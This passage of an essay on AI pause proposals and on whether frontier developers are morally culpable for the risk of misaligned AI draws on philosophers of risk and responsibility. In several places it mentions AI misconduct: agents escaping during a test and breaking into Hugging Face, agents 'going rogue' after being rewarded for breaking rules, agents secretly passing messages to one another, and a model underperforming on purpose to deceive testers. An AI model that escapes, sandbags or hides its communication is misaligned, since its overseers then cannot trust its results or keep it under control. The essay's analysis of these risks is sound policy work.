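| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every other leading developer | The others agreeing to pause | In principle, but without detailed terms |
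| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers in democracies, then China | Failing a safety checkpoint, which would hold back a release | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Nobody | Anthropic deciding that AI cannot be built safely | No |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Developers that accept the limits | Reaching a limit without adequate safeguards | Partly |

A company would have to name its rivals to turn any of these answers into a usable promise. "Every other major lab" might include Meta, whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown, and Chinese companies that have made no such offer. If all of them must agree, any one can block the pause. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has this problem because it comes into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China signed it in 1996 but are among those that have not ratified it. A shorter list would be easier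 to complete, but the companies on it would worry about everyone left off. The promise should also come from the company and its board, so that it survives a change of chief executive.

Someone would also have to check that rival companies had stopped. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do much of this, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They could inspect training schedules and chip use from inside the companies, which would give far better evidence than public statements. But they can inspect only the companies that let them in. Checking Chinese developers would require an agreement between governments, and so far the United States and China have set up only a hotline for reporting incidents.

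The companies would then need to agree on what to pause and what would trigger it, either a date or a rule that the pause starts when the last company signs. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means, and a promise to pause "frontier development" is almost as vague. If it covered only pre-training, a company could go on improving its existing models and using them for research. Anthropic's delay had an estimated effect of two to three days, which shows how little that kind of pause might achieve. A better promise would limit how much computing power a company may use to develop models. The company could use the rest to serve customers, which would keep it in business, or to do safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses both uses.

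Competition law is a more respectable reason for the executives to delay. Companies that agree with each other to hold back their products may be breaking it, which is why Amodei wants the American government to grant a waiver. But an executive could promise to pause on condition that the government permits the agreement. That promise would carry no legal risk and would show that he intended to use the waiver.

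### What campaigners made of the answers

Stop the AI Race praised Hassabis, but the later talk of pacing did not satisfy the group. After Amodei and Altman asked for government intervention and the federal government did not act, Trazzi called a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. He wanted San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city. Much of the training takes place in data centres elsewhere, so a local order would do little unless the companies chose to apply it there too.

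Zvi Mowshowitz, who had signed FLI's call for a prohibition, supported much of the legislation Amodei proposed but rejected his theory of competition. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains do not justify the race, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". A reader of StanislavKrym's post was more favourable to Anthropic, pointing out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

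Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction, but disagreed with Amodei about how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even that is longer than the lead he says American companies have over China, so they would need either a bigger lead or Chinese cooperation. He hopes to protect the lead by keeping advanced chips from China, which may make cooperation harder. Lifland expects the world to need many years, which is longer than any plausible lead.

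He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for anyone else, and then try very hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Going first solves the problem of everyone waiting for everyone else, but the United States would lose some of its lead, and Leicht considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. Whether the pause is worth that loss depends on how likely it is to persuade Beijing, and nobody has tried it.

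## Whether the risk of misaligned AI makes its developers culpable

The campaigns accuse developers in different words, but most of their accusations depend on the same argument:

1. Training ever more powerful models carries a serious risk of catastrophe, because the models may be misaligned.
2. The developers know this.
3. They could stop.
4. The people they put at risk have not consented.
5. The developers have no adequate excuse or justification.

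If all five premises are true, the developers are culpable now, even if no catastrophe ever happens. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse. The bridge holds, but Hansson points out that most people would still think she acted wrongly.

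The fifth premise covers two sorts of defence. Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was right, perhaps because stopping would have led to more deaths. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies that they deserve blame, perhaps because they were coerced.

### How serious is the risk?

Almost anything people do could conceivably end in disaster. Decker notes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a driver may run someone over, and that a person playing outside might catch a disease that wipes out humanity. Raising the risk of death for others therefore cannot be enough to make an act wrong.

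The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts this for tiny risks. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), he writes that a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a new model ending civilisation would hardly be worth worrying about. Crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. But he thinks the actual risk is well into double-digit percentages, and he concludes that the leading companies are acting impermissibly.

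People disagree about how much extinction risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

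Nobody can measure the risk, so campaigners cannot prove that it is high and developers cannot prove that it is low. Whether developers are culpable therefore depends a lot on which side has to prove its case. Häggström thinks developers should have to. Hansson gives this position some support, arguing that a decision-maker who suspects that a chemical is dangerous should not wait for full scientific proof before acting. However, he also wants scientists to judge the early evidence carefully, so an alarming story alone would not justify action.

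The early evidence on AI, from experiments and from the break-in at Hugging Face, is enough to justify precautions. An executive who privately puts the risk at 10 per cent cannot reasonably deny that it is serious, even if others find the evidence unconvincing.

### Foreseeing a kind of failure

A catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence could be foreseeable even though nobody can say in advance what the system would want or how it would get it. A developer might claim otherwise, but people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the details. In one of Hansson's examples, 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About 15 of them fall ill, and no doctor can tell which five would otherwise have stayed healthy. A company that knowingly exposed them could not defend itself by saying that it had no way to predict who would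 fall ill.

The same applies to OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July 2026, when some kind of escape was foreseeable even though the target was not.

Extinction is harder to foresee in this sense. Researchers can count leukaemia patients, but they have no past superintelligences to study, so they must rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Whether that amounts to knowledge depends partly on what is at stake. Hansson imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse, because he would need to be much more certain even though he had learned nothing new about the revolver. An executive may likewise be entitled to call an AI takeover unlikely in conversation, but need far better grounds to risk everyone's life on that opinion.

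Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project's test of the first atomic bomb. Some of the project's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, and the project went ahead with the test even though they had written that further work was "highly desirable". OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. It released the model while acknowledging that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

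By writing this, OpenAI admitted only that catastrophe is possible. The premise about knowledge is therefore true only if it means that developers know catastrophe is a real possibility, not that they know it is coming. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so knowing that catastrophe is possible is enough to meet its knowledge requirement.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

The developers could stop training, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both postponed some of it. No company could remove the danger by stopping alone, but continuing is still a voluntary decision.

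Most people have also not consented to the risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in the back seat whether to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing them. AI companies, by contrast, have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

It is less clear how much the lack of consent matters. If everyone had to consent to every risk, Hansson writes, you could forbid me to drive through your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates". He proposes instead that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right gives way only when the risk belongs to a fair social arrangement for sharing risks, from which the person exposed also benefits. Driving might pass this test, because the people it endangers can also drive.

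Developers could argue that frontier training passes Hansson's test too, because extinction would kill executives along with everyone else and a cure for cancer could help people everywhere. But Hansson also requires that people get a fair share of the benefits. He considers a society unfair if a protected upper class gains greatly while a lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. A farmer who never uses a chatbot faces the same risk of extinction from AI as Sam Altman, but no institution guarantees the farmer a share of what OpenAI earns or discovers. By Hansson's test, which he calls preliminary, developers do not yet have a right to impose this risk, though they might acquire one if governments set and enforced fair terms.

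Häggström wants collective consent instead of an individual veto. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No existing institution could hold such a vote. Elected governments could give more limited consent by debating the risk openly and passing laws to authorise the work, but a government does not consent for its citizens merely by failing to regulate.

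A defender of the companies might reply that dying patients have not consented to a pause either. The right Hansson describes protects people from dangers that others create, and a company that stops training AI does not cause anyone's cancer. This answer works less well for a ban, because the government would be preventing people from developing a possible cure.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

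The competitor argument predates the debate over frontier AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in 1975 in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research. He says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused, but Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same.

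Glover nevertheless finds the argument hard to refute, because he judges acts mainly by their consequences. He answers that refusing a job in weapons research seldom has exactly the same consequences as accepting it. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead. His refusal may make the research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover admits that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might be right to accept.

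The leaders of frontier companies are in a very different position. If one of them closed their company's training programme and said publicly that the work was too dangerous, legislators around the world would hear about it. The company's researchers could work on safety instead, though some would probably join a rival.

Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's act encourages others to do the same, as when people rush to sell a falling currency. Häggström's history of the AI industry fits this description. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI later grew out of distrust of OpenAI. The founders of each new company could tell themselves that they would be more careful than their rivals, but they also gave those rivals another competitor to fear. A company that now says it cannot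 leave the race should therefore answer for its part in creating it, even if it is right that leaving would do harm.

### What one company's exit might achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if a company stays in the race. Its exit might slow the race and reduce the risk a little, or a less careful rival might hire its staff, win its customers and increase the risk.

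| The company's choice | Risk of extinction | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 10% | None |
| It leaves and the race slows | 9.8% | 16 million fewer |
| It leaves and a less careful rival gains | 10.1% | 8 million more |

The last column is the change in risk multiplied by the number of people. A fall of 0.2 percentage points is 0.002, and 0.002 × 8 billion is 16 million.

If leaving would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent, an executive might object that 98 per cent of the danger would remain. In Glover's view, this is a mistake about scale, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) calls a "size illusion". Saving one person matters just as much when millions of others are still in danger. An executive who knew that leaving would have this effect could not use the competitor argument, and would have to show that AI's benefits justified staying.

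If leaving would increase the risk from 10 to 10.1 per cent, the company does less harm by staying, and campaigners should not blame it merely for staying. They could still blame it for careless testing, or for lobbying against rules that would bind its rivals too. A treaty that halved the risk would save an expected 400 million lives, fifty times as many as the company would save by staying. A company that stays because its rivals are less careful therefore has a very strong reason to support such a treaty.

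Some people would refuse to take part even then. Glover discusses a principle from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but doubts that they always act rightly. He considers Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who meets soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if the traveller kills one. Glover thinks that someone who refused in order to protect his own integrity would be making other people suffer for it. In the invented example, if a company left to avoid taking part, the expected number of deaths would rise by eight million.

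Real executives do not know which result they would get. If these were the only two possibilities, an executive would have to be more than two-thirds confident that leaving would backfire to justify staying, because at any lower probability leaving would save lives on average. The threshold depends on the invented figures, but a company that uses the competitor argument needs evidence that its exit would make things worse. Someone whose fortune depends on staying should be especially suspicious if they find that evidence convincing.

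An executive who examined the question honestly and got it wrong would deserve less blame than one who never examined it. Glover distinguishes judging an act from judging the person who does it, but campaigners often treat the two as the same.

Expected deaths are also an imperfect guide to action. Hansson explains that averages work well for road safety because there are many separate accidents, which makes the total fairly predictable. Extinction can happen only once, so the figure of 16 million does not predict how many people would live or die. It still shows that a small change in an enormous risk can matter more than most of what a company does.

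### The cost of delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make extinction a serious academic subject, has given developers one of their strongest defences. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

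His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. This holds when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 per cent, still far above the 10 per cent in the invented example.

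But the choice usually includes building superintelligence later, not just now or never. When Bostrom allows safety research to reduce the risk over time, waiting is often best in his model, usually for less than ten years. A simple count of lives gives a similar result. Eliminating a 10 per cent risk of extinction would save an expected 800 million people, about as many as die in 13 years. So even if superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, a pause of up to 13 years would be worthwhile on this count if it removed the risk entirely. Similarly, the 16 million lives that one company might save by leaving would justify a delay of about three months.

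Bostrom's argument is therefore a good objection to an endless ban, but a much weaker one to a pause that makes AI safer. Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now, and says that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Including future generations would usually strengthen the case for caution, since extinction would prevent them all from existing.

Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. A related problem is that Bostrom's simplest formula relies on averages. It would also justify killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would think acceptable, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hansson makes the same complaint about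 ordinary risk analysis, which lets a benefit to one person cancel out a harm to another.

In a more sympathetic version of his case, Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour moving faster. This is a serious challenge to healthy campaigners in rich countries. But it assumes that the poor would receive the new treatments, which no company can promise.

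### Safety research at the frontier

Developers also say they need to build advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, and Bostrom supports this argument. Until such systems exist, researchers must study weaker ones and guess which findings will still apply. Once the advanced systems exist, he expects weeks or months of rapid progress on safety, then perhaps another year of fairly fast progress before the easier problems run out. In some versions of his model, the best strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology faster to reach this stage and then pausing before releasing it.

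The burst of progress is an assumption of the model, and Häggström gives reasons to doubt it. Testers cannot try every situation an AI model will meet. A capable AI model might also deceive them, for example by performing badly on purpose so that they underestimate it. Testing also requires running the AI model, which may be dangerous, as the July break-in showed.

Bostrom's plan also requires a company to stop when it has the most to gain by continuing. He acknowledges that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A developer using this defence should therefore be able to say in advance which results would make it stop. Even if safety research requires someone to work at the frontier, it does not require several companies to race there.

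A pause could also backfire. Bostrom worries that governments might exempt national security work, which would move AI development into military programmes with less public scrutiny. He also fears that a temporary pause might become permanent. Campaigners need to answer these objections when they design a pause, but a badly designed treaty would not excuse a company's carelessness.

### Is the danger too speculative?

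Some developers think critics are too confident in theories about how AI will behave. Dario Amodei, in a passage that Häggström quotes, writes that people who do not build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. He has worked with these systems for over a decade and has repeatedly seen them behave in ways nobody predicted.

That is a reasonable argument against being certain of doom. But if AI is so hard to predict, it is also hard to be confident that AI will be safe. Häggström replies that Amodei owes the public specific reasons to expect the theory to fail in humanity's favour.

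The claim that the danger is speculative is also hard to reconcile with the argument about delay. Superintelligence could cure ageing within a few years only if it were extraordinarily capable, and a system that capable might also be able to overpower people. A company cannot treat the cures as near enough to justify hurrying while dismissing the danger as science fiction, unless it has a separate reason to believe it can control the system. The defence that the danger is small therefore depends on progress in alignment, and Anthropic's alignment lead has said that this progress is not enough for superintelligence.

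### Many hands

Even if a company has acted wrongly, it may be hard to say who in it deserves blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, first published in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that each can say that others were responsible. Thompson rejects the common solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He prefers to ask what each person contributed and how far that person acted voluntarily.

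In an AI company, this method would put more of the blame on executives than on junior engineers, who have much less control over training. According to *Restoring Responsibility*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Thompson, he assigns the greatest responsibility to those who design an institution. Managers who create a company in which warnings get lost are therefore responsible for more than the particular warnings they ignored. Thompson also assigns some responsibility to junior staff, judging them by what an average person in their position could have done.

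The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish between a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, and fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different parts of it. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a case of fragmented responsibility, in which OpenAI's on-call staff and their managers are each to blame for part of what happened.

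A gap in responsibility is more likely to arise among several companies than within one. If every company could truthfully say that its own exit would change nothing, each would have a defence and nobody would be to blame for the danger they create together. An agreement to stop together would close this gap, and a company that refused a workable agreement would lose its defence.

### Blaming the race

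Some people prefer to blame the AI race itself. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a careful version of this approach, using the clothing industry as her example. Factory owners who mistreat workers often say they cannot afford better conditions because their rivals would undercut them. The big retailers say they do not own the factories, and shoppers say they have nothing to do with it.

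Under what Young calls the liability model, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. Under her "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. People can fulfil that responsibility only by acting together. If her model were applied to AI, investors, chipmakers, governments and perhaps customers would share this responsibility with developers.

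Her account explains why closing one company might achieve little. She notes that anti-sweatshop campaigners rarely ask for a factory to close, because two more are likely to open elsewhere. It also explains why accusations can be counterproductive. People who feel blamed tend to look for someone else to blame, as OpenAI did when California sued it. Campaigners who want executives to sign a joint agreement may do better to ask for their help than to call them murderers.

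But Young does not excuse the companies, because she keeps the liability model for managers who abuse workers and says that people with more power over a system have more responsibility to change it. The factory owners with the best excuse run small businesses close to bankruptcy. A frontier developer that spends billions on data centres and can get a meeting at the White House is much more like the big retailers.

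The liability model also fits AI better than it fits clothing. Young needs another model for sweatshops because thousands of companies and millions of shoppers contribute to them, and nobody can trace a particular worker's suffering to a particular purchase. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their records show who approved each run. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her approach can lead people to play down culpability, such as that of the American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. Blaming "the race" could likewise lead people to play down the culpability of AI executives. The race explains much of their behaviour but does not automatically excuse it, a point Häggström makes about their motives in general.

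### When misalignment is an accusation and when it is an excuse

Developers do not intend their AI to be misaligned, which is a good defence against Stop AI's charge of attempted murder but not against a charge of recklessness.

Misalignment is part of the case against developers if they knew about this weakness before they decided to train or test a system, and went ahead without adequate safeguards.

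The same talk excuses developers when speakers describe what the machine did but leave out the decisions that made it possible. "The agents went rogue" may be accurate, but it omits who rewarded them for breaking rules and who let the test continue. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" were right to object to such language, though the fault is in the omission, not in the idea of misalignment.

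Misalignment can be a legitimate excuse. If a model fails in a way that no one had reason to expect, after its developer has tested it thoroughly, restricted its access and prepared to shut it down, the developer may owe compensation to anyone the model harms but deserves little blame. The excuse weakens with each similar failure. The first developer whose agents secretly pass messages to one another may be able to say that nobody saw it coming, but no frontier developer can say that now that OpenAI has published its account of the July break-in.
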